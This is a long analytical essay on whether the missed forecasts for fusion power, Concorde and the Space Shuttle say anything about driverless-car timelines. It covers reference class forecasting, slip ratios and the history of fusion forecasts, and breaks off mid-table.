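# Fusion power, the Space Shuttle and Concorde as evidence about driverless-car forecasts

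## The argument and the objection to it

In a driverless car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates without human help. In the 2010s, companies and officials began to announce dates for the arrival of these cars, many of them around 2020. Most of those dates passed with people still driving.

Sceptics' explanation was that engineers keep underestimating hard problems. Their usual examples are fusion power (electricity from joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the Sun), the Space Shuttle (NASA's partly reusable spacecraft, which flew from 1981 to 2011) and Concorde (the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003). Each disappointed its confident backers. Critics reply that these are poor comparisons, because people drive cars every day but nobody has ever done the job of a fusion reactor.

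### How three sceptics argued

In *Where's My Self-Driving Car?*, the neurologist and science writer Steven Novella (2021) asked why progress had stalled at driver assistance, which still requires a person to stay alert behind the wheel. He recalled that Anthony Foxx, then US Secretary of Transportation, had declared in 2016 that fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021. In hindsight, Novella found the delay "completely predictable". The same thing had happened with fusion reactors, gene therapy, stem-cell therapy, the hydrogen economy and flying cars.

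Novella argues that people extend past progress in a straight line, assuming that if ten years brought a technology this far, ten more will finish it. But tools can improve exponentially, as computer chips did, and problems can also get exponentially harder, especially where safety is at stake and the last stretch towards perfect reliability is the hardest. Technologists of the 1950s thought fusion reactors were close, then found that a hot plasma gets harder to confine the further they push it. A few severe reactions to gene therapy in the 1990s, one of them fatal, set the field back about two decades. Novella concedes that nobody can easily tell beforehand whether the tools will improve faster than the problems get harder. His example of the tools improving faster is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early.

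Gene therapy, another of his precedents, is arguably closer to driverless cars than fusion is, because rare harm to patients held it back, whereas fusion researchers were still struggling to make a reactor work.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, estimates how soon a technology will arrive by how much practical experience people already have with it. *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success* (IEEE Spectrum, November 2018) gives a rough scale. A technology that physics allows but nobody has demonstrated in a laboratory is a long way off. One that exists only as prototypes is still distant. If people already use versions of it at scale and only gradual refinement remains, it may come fairly soon.

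Electric cars do well on this ladder. Manufacturers have more than a century of experience with brakes, windows and steering, and the roads, insurers and licensing offices already exist. Reusable rockets also do well, because their engineers could draw on the V-2, the lunar module and a vertical-landing test rocket of the 1990s. Fusion reactors, flying cars and the Hyperloop (passenger capsules in a nearly airless tube) do badly. So do self-driving cars, whose developers, Brooks says, are attempting something with "no real precedent".

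Brooks's reasons are mostly practical. A driverless car has to read temporary signs at roadworks and know when it is sensible to bend the letter of the law. Human drivers communicate to settle who enters a lane first, and a driverless car needs another way to do this. He also cites the price of sensors, legal liability and public attitudes. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had begun running cars without safety drivers near Phoenix within the previous year, and Brooks judged that effort to be at the demonstration stage.

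A ranking of this kind goes out of date as practice accumulates. A technology that was at the prototype stage in 2018 may no longer be there in 2026, so Brooks's rule can give a different answer later without having been wrong earlier. His list also fits poorly with the Space Shuttle, one of the sceptics' favourite examples. Brooks counts reusable rockets among the easier projects, and neither he nor Novella mentions the Shuttle.

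Vaclav Smil, a professor emeritus at the University of Manitoba, takes the longest historical view. According to Publishers Weekly's review, his 2023 book *Invention and Innovation* describes three types of failed invention. Some, such as the pesticide DDT, proved so harmful that governments banned them. Others, such as airships and supersonic aircraft, were expected to dominate their markets but did not. People are still waiting for the rest, including controlled fusion. Smil then turns from this history to present-day promises, including driverless cars.

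Smil classes Concorde, which worked but lost its market, separately from fusion power, which has not yet reached a market. Sceptics often mention the two together.

### The argument in premises

Pooled together, the three authors' reasoning comes to something like this:

1. Forecasters expected early success from fusion power, supersonic airliners, gene therapy and similar projects. Those projects came decades late, shrank to a niche, or have not arrived.
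2. The misses had a common cause. Forecasters projected early progress forward and had too little practical experience to see the difficulties ahead.
3. Driverless cars resemble those projects in the relevant ways. The technology is new and complex, it has to be very safe, and nobody had run it at scale.
4. People who forecast driverless cars reasoned in the same way as the earlier forecasters.
5. Therefore driverless cars will also fall short of their forecasts.

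Few people would dispute the individual histories in premise 1, but the argument is weak because sceptics chose only disappointments. Ambitious projects sometimes go well, as Novella's example of the genome project and Brooks's example of electric cars show. Without a count of the successes, the list shows that large misses happen but not how often.

On premise 2, Novella and Brooks name different causes, which lead to different predictions. If difficulty climbs as a system nears perfect reliability, progress on driverless cars should stall after impressive demonstrations. If the trouble is inexperience, forecasts should improve as companies log more driving. Both explanations could be true, but neither explains Concorde very well, since it flew passengers for 27 years and its trouble was that hardly any airline bought it.

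Premise 4 is true of only some forecasters. Foxx named a year by which the cars would be everywhere. Novella also cites a 2010 article that put the technology "at least 8 years" away, which is consistent with its arrival in 2018 or later. Treating the two forecasts as alike makes the forecasting record look more uniform than it was.

That leaves premise 3, the claim of resemblance, which carries most of the weight and draws most of the fire.

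### Late, never, or not worth the money

"Fall short" in the conclusion can mean that driverless cars arrive late, never arrive, or arrive and work but lose money. People who cite the old projects often switch between these meanings, but each needs its own evidence.

Novella argued that driverless cars would arrive late. In 2021 he had "little doubt" that developers would succeed, at least to some extent, and he reported a consensus that it would take at least another decade. He also described a phase of disappointment after the hype, when naysayers announce that the technology will never happen. After that phase, he thought, a technology may fade away, settle into a niche, or succeed decades behind schedule. Brooks also expected engineers to solve the problems "eventually", but more slowly than enthusiasts thought. For him, the true proof comes when the makers profit from sales to individuals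 or fleet operators.

So neither of them predicted that driverless cars would never arrive, which is the boldest of the three claims and the easiest to refute. A single driverless service on ordinary streets disproves it, at least for cars that stay within a limited area. Fusion is strong evidence for expecting driverless cars to be late, but weak evidence that they will never arrive, since an unfinished project may yet succeed.

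Concorde is evidence that driverless cars may not be profitable, but it is not evidence that they cannot work, because Concorde itself worked. Company accounts are needed to judge profitability, since a car running without a driver shows that the technology works but not what each trip costs to provide.

### The objection

The objection is to premise 3. People already do the task that driverless cars are being built to do, with ordinary eyesight and on the same roads, under the same rules, with the same pedals and wheel. Developers therefore know that the task is possible and roughly what information it takes. They can train a computer on recordings of human drivers, compare the machine's crash record with the human one, and put a person in the seat to take over while the machine is still unreliable. Nobody does the work of a fusion reactor, a space shuttle or a supersonic airliner, so the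 engineers on those projects had no one to watch or copy. On this view, those projects were a different kind of undertaking, and their delays are little evidence about driverless cars.

When Brooks wrote that self-driving cars lacked a precedent, he meant that nobody had experience of putting such machines into service, and human drivers don't provide that experience. He also points out that the Sun had always shown fusion to be possible, as had the hydrogen bomb that the United States set off in 1952. That proof did not speed up the development of a fusion reactor. The objection therefore has to rest on the other things a driver provides, such as recordings and a benchmark. Novella did see human drivers as a resource, since he thought developers might have to work out how they handle unusual situations and reproduce the process in software, but he still expected to wait at least ten years.

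The disagreement depends on how much work developers save because humans can already drive. If they save most of it, fusion power, the Space Shuttle and Concorde are nearly irrelevant to driverless-car forecasts. If human drivers mainly show that the task can be done, sceptics can no longer argue that driverless cars will never arrive, but can still argue that the cars will be late.

### Level 4, Level 5 and robotaxis

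"Driverless" covers vehicles with very different abilities. Engineers and regulators classify them using *J3016* (2021), the six-level scale (0 to 5) published by the vehicle standards body SAE International. Up to Level 2, a person drives, with varying amounts of help. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request.

At **Level 4** the system does all the driving and handles its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a safe stop, so everyone aboard is a passenger. It works only within set limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, such as particular areas, road types, speeds, weather or hours of the day.

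**Level 5** removes those limits. The car must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. It need not drive through a white-out snowstorm or along a flooded road, because those conditions would stop a human driver too. Level 5 is therefore defined by what a human driver can do, which gives some support to the critics' view that driving is unlike fusion.

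A Level 4 claim means little without a stated domain. SAE International notes that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, so a forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" with no stated domain was already true when it was made. An observer also cannot tell a car's level by watching it, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. Remote help makes the level even harder to judge. If a Level 4 car stops at unexpected roadworks and a remote employee sends it a new path, it still counts as Level 4, but if the employee steers it, that is remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation.

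A **robotaxi** is a car for hire that carries passengers with no driver aboard. Present-day robotaxis are Level 4, and their domain has boundaries that can be drawn on a map. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that the Los Angeles zone extends down the coast to Torrance and that the Nashville zone has grown south to include the zoo.

Robotaxis now operate in more than a dozen US cities. Waymo alone was in 14 at the start of September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Anyone can therefore check the old forecasts against a working service.

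### What counts as deployment

Checking a forecast requires an agreed endpoint, but "deployment", the word forecasters tend to use, can be defined in more than one way, even by a single regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for driverless cars. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines deployment as any operation of an autonomous vehicle on public roads outside a testing programme that the department has authorised. A draft text from the California DMV (2025) instead defines it by use by members of the public, or by sale, lease or carriage for a fee. The California Code of Regulations defines testing as operation by a manufacturer's own employees, contractors or designees to assess, demonstrate and validate the technology.

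If a company gives free rides in its own cars under a permit other than a testing permit, that counts as deployment under the wording in the order. Under the draft wording it arguably does not, because the rides are free and the company, rather than the public, operates the cars. A forecast of "deployment by 2020" could therefore be right under one wording and wrong under the other.

The most useful definition of deployment for scoring forecasts is that members of the public can ride on public roads, outside any testing programme, for a fare or in a car they have bought, with nobody driving from inside the car or remotely. The definition also has to specify the area the service covers and whether the forecaster meant the first such service or cars in general use. Foxx's forecast fails however these details are specified, because he said driverless cars would be everywhere.

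Brooks's predictions show how much the judgement of a forecast can depend on its wording. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he promised to review every year until 2050 (Brooks 2026). One was for a driverless taxi service in a major US city "no earlier than" 2022, with marked pick-up and drop-off points, like bus stops, and limits on weather and time of day. He excluded vehicles on a fixed route, which he regards as shuttle buses, and complained that the existing services admitted only a few carefully approved riders. A service that collected people at any kerb would not match his description, even though that is harder to do.

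The first test came in 2019, when Waymo started carrying passengers in Chandler, Arizona, in cars with no human driver in them. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, called this a big step forward but judged that it was not yet a driverless taxi service. An optimist who had forecast driverless taxis for 2019 could still have claimed success.

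## How a forecast is drawn from past projects

A sceptic who cites fusion power as evidence against driverless cars is predicting one project's outcome from the history of others. Psychologists and planners have studied this kind of forecast for decades, and it is often more accurate than one based on the project's own plan. But it needs a record of many outcomes, which the sceptics' list of disappointments does not provide.

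### Inside and outside views

A forecaster taking the **inside view** lists the steps in the project's plan, estimates how long each will take and allows for the obstacles she can foresee. If she takes the **outside view**, she sets the plan aside and looks at how long similar projects took. The distinction comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people rely on the details of the case in front of them and neglect the record of similar cases.

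In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) retells an example from Kahneman's career. Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for a new school subject in Israel. Each member wrote down how many months the work still needed, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the current team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

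The expert already knew about the other teams, but he wrote down an optimistic guess because nobody had yet prompted him to make the comparison.

The outside view helps whatever the planner's temperament, because a planner can allow only for the obstacles they can foresee. The recorded duration of a past project includes the delays caused by illnesses, funding gaps and bad luck that nobody foresaw.

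### How students judged their own deadlines

Kahneman and Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, looked for it among Canadian university students.

Researchers telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis and asked when each would hand it in. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 11 of the 37 finished by the date they thought most likely. The researchers had also asked each student for a finishing date if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by that date.

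Students who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did (the correlation was 0.77), so their estimates were a good guide to the order in which they would finish. On average, though, the estimated dates were about three weeks too early.

A thesis is an unusual task, so the researchers next asked 104 students about coursework and chores they meant to finish within a week. Coursework took 10.7 days instead of the expected 5.8, and chores took 9.2 instead of 5.0. Students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest, which counts against the idea that students simply wanted to look efficient. The predictions were also more than vague hopes, since students felt about 74% sure of meeting their coursework dates, though they met only 37% of them.

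In a third study, students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting. On average, 71% of those thoughts were about plans for the task, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about things that might go wrong. When the researchers asked about earlier delays, students blamed one-off causes for their own delays more than for their friends' delays, and people who see all their past delays as one-offs have no reason to expect another.

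The fourth study tested a remedy. Students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial lasting about an hour, and the computer logged when they finished. Before predicting when they would finish, some recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Others recalled this and also worked out what it implied for this assignment.

| Before predicting, students | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in either direction (days) | Finished by the predicted time |
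|---|---|---|---|---|
| received no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling past tasks changed students' forecasts little until they connected those tasks with the current one. Making that connection removed the optimism, but their forecasts were still typically off by nearly two days, because they now guessed too late about as often as too early. An outside view can make forecasts right on average without making individual forecasts more precise.

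In the last study, observers predicting when other people would finish drew more on those people's past performance, and they overestimated how long the work would take. Sceptics of driverless cars are observers too, so they can be inaccurate even though they have no plan of their own to favour. *Planning Fallacy*, an online essay, recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took and accepting the "hideously long" answer, without allowing for anything special about the new project. The essay limits this advice to projects that are broadly similar to earlier ones, and critics of the fusion comparison deny that driverless cars are similar enough to fusion.

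### From a set of past projects to a forecast

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. As Flyvbjerg describes it, a forecaster works through these steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past projects, large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison.
2. Collect the recorded outcomes and arrange them from best to worst, to see how often each size of overrun occurred.
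3. Place the new project in that distribution. Without evidence that it differs from the others, it belongs in the middle, with the same spread of possible outcomes around it.
4. Adjust the project's own estimate to match, by an amount that depends on how much risk the funder will accept.

In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used past projects to adjust cost estimates for Britain's Department for Transport. Their comparison group for roads had 172 completed projects. Adding 15% to the estimate for a new road gives it an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 32% gives it a four-in-five chance. A road estimated at £100 million would therefore get a budget of £115 million or £132 million. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller addition only if managers have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the planners of the earlier projects did.

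The first practical use came in the same year, with a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Outside reviewers applied the department's figures for rail, which were based on 46 comparable projects according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects (2013)*. They estimated that a budget of £357 million would have a 50% chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at £776 million, or roughly £628 million in 2004 prices. The line as built was not quite the one the reviewers had assessed, but the outside view was clearly too optimistic too. The reviewers had warned that it might be, because the plan was at an earlier stage than the department's figures assumed.

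### Which kinds of project overrun

Flyvbjerg's group has since gathered costs for 25 types of project. The selection below comes from *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, which compares the Games with other large projects. The figures exclude inflation.

| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | On or under budget | Over by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |
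| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Road | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% |
| Electricity transmission | 54 | 5% | 63% | 4% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

Engineers don't always underestimate costs. Most of the solar and transmission projects in the bottom rows came in on or under budget, and hardly any went badly over. Builders of solar farms install the same panel thousands of times, so they get far more practice within a single project than builders of nuclear power stations do.

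Most IT projects met their budgets, but the average overrun was 73%, so a minority must have gone far over. An average describes such a class poorly, so a forecaster needs the whole distribution of overruns. Forecasters often disagree about which class of past projects to use, and that choice can matter more than any later step. Correcting a budget using the record of nuclear power projects would more than double it, while using the record of solar projects would barely change it.

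These figures are for costs, while the argument about driverless cars is mostly about dates. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, cite average time overruns of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power. These delays are much shorter than the decades sceptics have in mind when they mention fusion, but builders of roads and dams already know how to make what they have promised.

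### The slip ratio

A convenient measure for dates is the **slip ratio**, the time a project took divided by the time its forecasters predicted, both counted from the day of the forecast. A time overrun of 74% is a slip ratio of 1.74. Kahneman's curriculum team took eight years to finish a job that its members had estimated at 18 to 30 months, so their ratios ranged from 3.2 to 5.3. For the thesis students, the average time taken divided by the average prediction is about 1.6.

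Suppose a company says its new machine will be ready in five years, and five similar projects had slip ratios of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5 and 4 (invented for this example). Multiplying each ratio by five years gives 5, 7, 9, 12.5 and 20 years. The median forecast is the middle value, nine years, and the machine is as likely as not to be ready by then.

One of the five projects met its date, so five years is possible, though unlikely. Four of the five ratios give 12.5 years or less. The mean ratio, 2.14, gives 10.7 years, which is longer than the median estimate because the one very late project raises the mean. With only five cases, these odds are rough.

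Multiplying by 1.8 assumes that the company's forecast is as optimistic as the old ones were. If its engineers have already lengthened their estimate to allow for past delays, the multiplication counts those delays twice. The method also needs forecasts that give an expected date. Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions give only an earliest year, so a ratio based on them would not show how late a project was compared with its expected date.

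### Projects that have not finished

We can calculate only a minimum slip ratio for a project that is still under way. If its backers promised a result in ten years and thirty have passed without one, the ratio will be at least 3.

Adding that project to the five invented ones makes six cases, so the median lies halfway between the third and fourth ratios, 1.8 and 2.5. That gives 2.15 and a forecast of 10.75 years. The forecaster doesn't need to know when the sixth project will end, because any final ratio above 3 gives the same median. Dropping the project for lack of an end date would return the forecast to nine years. Recording its ratio as 3, as though it had just finished, preserves the median but may make the worst outcomes look milder than they are.

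A forecaster learns less from a younger project. If the sixth project were still unfinished after only twelve years, against a promised ten, its final ratio would be at least 1.2. The median forecast could then fall anywhere from 8 to 10.75 years, depending on when the project finished.

Leaving out unfinished projects makes past projects look faster than they were, because late projects are the most likely to be unfinished when someone collects the data. In the thesis experiment, four of the 37 students had still not submitted when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, and the average of 55.5 days leaves them out. If two semesters are roughly 240 days, counting those four at that minimum raises the average to at least 75 days. Buehler and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their study of coursework and chores, calling their estimate of the bias in people's predictions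 conservative because it covered only finished tasks.

Abandoned projects need to be counted separately because they have no completion time. The curriculum teams that finished took seven to ten years, but 40% of teams gave up, so a new team had about a 60% chance of finishing within ten years.

Forecasts about driverless cars can be unfinished cases too. In 2016, Foxx forecast that the cars would be everywhere within five years. Ten years have passed and they are not, so the forecast's slip ratio is already at least 2.

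Forecasts for large public works are also hard to check because the backers may change what they are building. Moran and Shreedhar (2024), in *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making*, report that the estimated cost of HS2, a British high-speed railway, rose from an initial £50 billion to £106 billion by 2020. The government cut the scheme back sharply in 2023, so the final cost of the shorter railway will understate how far the original forecast missed.

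### Sincere optimism and deliberate low estimates

Forecasts can be too low because of **optimism bias**, a sincere tendency to expect one's own projects to go better than similar projects usually do, or because of **strategic misrepresentation**, the deliberate use of low estimates to win approval or funding.

Flyvbjerg doubts that poor data and models explain past forecasting errors. Honest technical errors should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as methods improve, but rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, and seventy years of transport data show no gain in accuracy. Cantarelli and colleagues report an opposing argument from the construction researcher Peter Love and others, who hold that complexity and uncertainty explain overruns better than bias does, and that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. This argument has some merit. A cost can triple but cannot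 fall below zero, so even unbiased errors can produce an average overrun. But this asymmetry is a weaker explanation for the typical project, since Flyvbjerg's rail projects needed an extra 40% for an even chance of staying within budget.

An honest forecaster will usually welcome better information. Flyvbjerg gives the example of new college students who, on average, expected to outperform 84% of their peers. Other students who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores had an average expectation 20% lower. That was still too high, but the students had no motive to resist the correction.

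A city competing for a railway grant has a motive to submit a flattering estimate, because it will lose the money if its estimate is realistic and its rivals' are flattering. Showing its officials the record of past projects will not help, because they may already know it. Flyvbjerg therefore recommends independent reviews, making promoters bear the cost of their own errors, and penalties, in serious cases criminal ones, for people who keep producing misleading forecasts. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management (2022)* proposes a rough rule for telling sincere bias from political bias. Bias is probably sincere in small projects that senior managers ignore, while in big projects of strategic importance it is probably political, with some sincere optimism mixed in.

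How far a slip ratio carries over to a new case also depends on what caused the slip. If the old ratios come from promoters who lowered their figures to win public money, applying them to engineers who had no such incentive would make an honest forecast too pessimistic. The method can also encourage more of the deliberate underestimation it corrects. Critics cited by Cantarelli and colleagues point out that a sponsor who expects officials to raise every estimate can start with a lower one.

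### Whether the method improves forecasts

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 large British transport projects approved after that date with 68 American ones whose planners did not use it. The average British overrun was 5%, against 38% in an earlier Treasury study of 50 public projects. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did so. American planners aimed for a 70% chance, and 53% of their projects stayed within budget.

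The improvement is large, but the comparison has weaknesses. The earlier British figure covers public projects of many kinds. Park counted only finished projects in both countries, and only cost increases that came after the design was complete. A bigger budget also reduces the overrun without making the project cheaper. As with the students, the correction removed most of the average error, but individual outcomes still varied widely, from 58% under budget to 176% over in Britain.

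Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method and judged the evidence generally positive but mixed. For 420 Turkish public buildings, it gave the best cost forecasts before design work, but statistical models did better afterwards. Iceland's road planners had little to gain from it because their estimates were already good. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building. The second error matters for driverless cars too, because an overly pessimistic forecast also misleads people, though the harm is harder to see.

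Most of these tests concern buildings, roads, railways and power plants of familiar design. Flyvbjerg warns that a suitable class of past projects is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Fusion is an extreme case, because nobody has completed a fusion power plant. Cantarelli and colleagues discuss work by Brown, Lux and Cowan, who advise people estimating the cost of such plants to base their estimates on other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

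## Fusion power: a goal still not reached

Fusion has the longest record of missed dates among the sceptics' three main examples. Physicists have forecast electricity from fusion since the 1950s, but no power station has yet run on it.

### Seven decades of forecasts

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He predicted that someone would find a way of "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner within the next two decades". Historians still quote the line, as in *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*. TIME's *The Atomic Future* took him to mean useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, when journalists at the next conference asked how much longer the work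 would take, he answered "Twenty minus two".

The size of Bhabha's error depends on whether he meant controlled fusion energy or electricity. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, records that by the mid-1990s, about 40 years after the speech, two experimental machines, one American and one European, had each released more than ten million watts of fusion power for a few seconds. That gives a slip ratio of 2 for controlled fusion energy. If he meant electricity, the ratio is already at least 3.5.

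Amasa Bishop, who directed the American programme in the 1950s, also thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two". The quotation comes from *When fusion was almost there*, a history page by ITER, the international fusion experiment under construction in southern France.

American forecasts are the best documented, because officials had to defend their budgets in Congress every year. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) reviews 42 years of committee reports. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, gave itself ten or eleven years to show that fusion was scientifically feasible, meaning roughly that the fuel could produce as much power as went into heating it. Officials at first expected a demonstration power plant in the mid-1990s, and by 1974 they had moved the date to the late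 1990s. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set the date at 2000. Four years later, officials were telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years off.

In 1990 an advisory committee proposed 2025 as the target date for the demonstration plant, and the Department of Energy kept that target until 1995. By 2000 the department had no target date.

The table shows how the main forecasts have fared up to December 2026.

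| Forecast made | Expected event | Expected date | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Useful electricity from fusion | 1975 | at least 3.5 |
| 1967 | Scientific feasibility, with magnetic machines | 1977 or 1978 | at least 5.4 |
| 1980 | US demonstration power plant | 2000 | at least 2.3 |
| 1990 | US demonstration power plant | 2025 | just over 1, and rising |
| 2004 | Laser fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers | about 2010 | about 3 (done in December 2022) |

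GAO (1979), Congress's auditing office, correctly warned a year before the 1980 law that the country should not look to fusion to solve its near- or mid-term energy problems.

### Is fusion always 30 years away?

According to an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested this in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* by collecting 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated the wait in years. They fitted a curve to the estimates for the first fusion plant to supply the grid. The curve gives a wait of 19.3 years in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022.

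Adding each expected wait to the year of its forecast gives arrival dates of 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. In the 1990s the expected date slipped by almost two years for every year that passed. In the following decade it slipped by about one year per year, as in the joke, and then it stopped moving. This is more encouraging than the joke, but the 2040 forecast cannot be checked yet.

The data are too rough to justify the decimals. The search was not systematic, and the curve fitted to the answers is statistically significant but a straight line is not. About a dozen of the 45 entries are not forecasts, because they only repeat the joke. Takeda and colleagues scored a 2011 book as a forecast of 50 years, although it set out to dispel the notion that fusion is "always 50 years away". Nearly all of these dozen entries concern commercial plants, so the figures for a first plant are more trustworthy.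 Takeda also has a stake in the answer as chief strategist of a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away*.

### Heat, density and time

Atomic nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide fast enough to get very close. In practice this means heating the fuel to roughly 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. ERDA, the agency that had taken over the American programme, said in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) that every other fuel needs at least five times the temperature.

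Heat is not enough, because most collisions between nuclei are near misses. The nuclei have to stay hot and crowded for long enough that fusion replaces the heat the plasma is losing. Let *n* be the number of nuclei per cubic metre, *T* the temperature, and τ the confinement time, which is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. Then, per cubic metre,

- heat supplied by fusion = *n*² × *R* × *E* ÷ 4
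- heat lost = 3*nT* ÷ τ

where *R* measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature and *E* is the energy that each reaction leaves in the plasma. The plasma keeps itself hot if the first quantity is at least as large as the second, which means that *n*τ must be at least 12*T* ÷ (*R* × *E*). Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, *R* grows roughly as the square of *T*. Multiplying both sides by *T* therefore leaves a nearly constant number on the right, and the condition becomes

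*n* × *T* × τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹

with temperature in thousands of electronvolts (one of these is about 11.6 million degrees). Physicists call the left-hand side the **triple product**. A magnetic machine might hold 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which is hundreds of thousands of times thinner than air. At 150 million degrees it would have to keep its heat for a little over two seconds. A laser takes the opposite route, crushing a pellet of fuel to many times the density of lead, so that the fuel burns before it can fly apart, in less than a billionth of a second.

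Because the three quantities are multiplied together, a record for one of them is weak evidence of how close a machine is to producing power. Dean notes that experiments now routinely exceed 50 million degrees. Keeping the heat in proved much harder than the physicists of the 1950s had hoped.

### What the plasma did

Those physicists planned to hold the plasma in magnetic fields, because no solid container would work. But a plasma carrying an electric current tends to buckle sideways or pinch itself off, and the early ones did so almost at once. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their machine, ZETA, had probably achieved fusion by heating. Within months they found that the instabilities had been driving a few nuclei together, and that most of the plasma was too cool. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had all run into the same difficulty, and they published their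 secret research that year.

In the late 1960s, Soviet researchers made progress with the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which a strong magnetic field running around the ring stiffens the plasma against the worst of the buckling. Tokamaks spread across the world, and Rowberg reports that the fusion power they produced rose by a factor of nearly a trillion in 30 years.

Small-scale turbulence carried heat out of the plasma faster than simple theory predicted. The most dependable remedy was a bigger machine, since heat takes longer to escape from a larger volume. But disruptions, in which the plasma collapses in a fraction of a second and releases its energy into the walls, are worse in larger tokamaks. Physicists measure a machine's performance by its gain, the fusion power produced divided by the power used to heat the plasma. By 1999 the best tokamaks had reached a gain of about 0.6,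 while a working reactor needs more than 10.

Researchers also learned slowly because the machines had to be large. A team with an idea about why one machine fell short may have to wait ten years or more to test it on the next.

### What a power plant needs besides net energy

In a deuterium–tritium reaction, only about 20% of the energy stays with charged particles, which the magnetic field can hold. Neutrons carry the rest into the surrounding structure, where they supply the heat that a plant would turn into electricity. They also knock atoms out of place in the metal and make it radioactive. No test facility reproduces the neutron bombardment of a working power plant, so engineers cannot yet be sure how often a plant's inner walls would need replacing.

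The supply of tritium is a second obstacle. Tritium hardly exists in nature, and half of any stock decays every 12 years. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms a year, while the world's civilian stock, mostly a by-product of Canadian-type fission reactors, is a few tens of kilograms. A fusion plant would therefore have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons strike it. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons will be lost, so designers plan to add beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons when hit. Nobody has yet run a complete system of this kind on a fusion machine.

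Rowberg expected the engineering to be about as hard as the physics. Most early forecasters were predicting fusion power, but the problems they knew about were mainly in plasma physics.

### The reply that Congress never paid

People who work on fusion respond that the forecasts depended on funding that never came. Their best evidence is the 1976 plan, in which ERDA's planners described five levels of effort, called "Logics", and said when each might lead to a demonstration plant.

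| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost until then, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I: steady research | possibly never | not given |
| II: moderate growth | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
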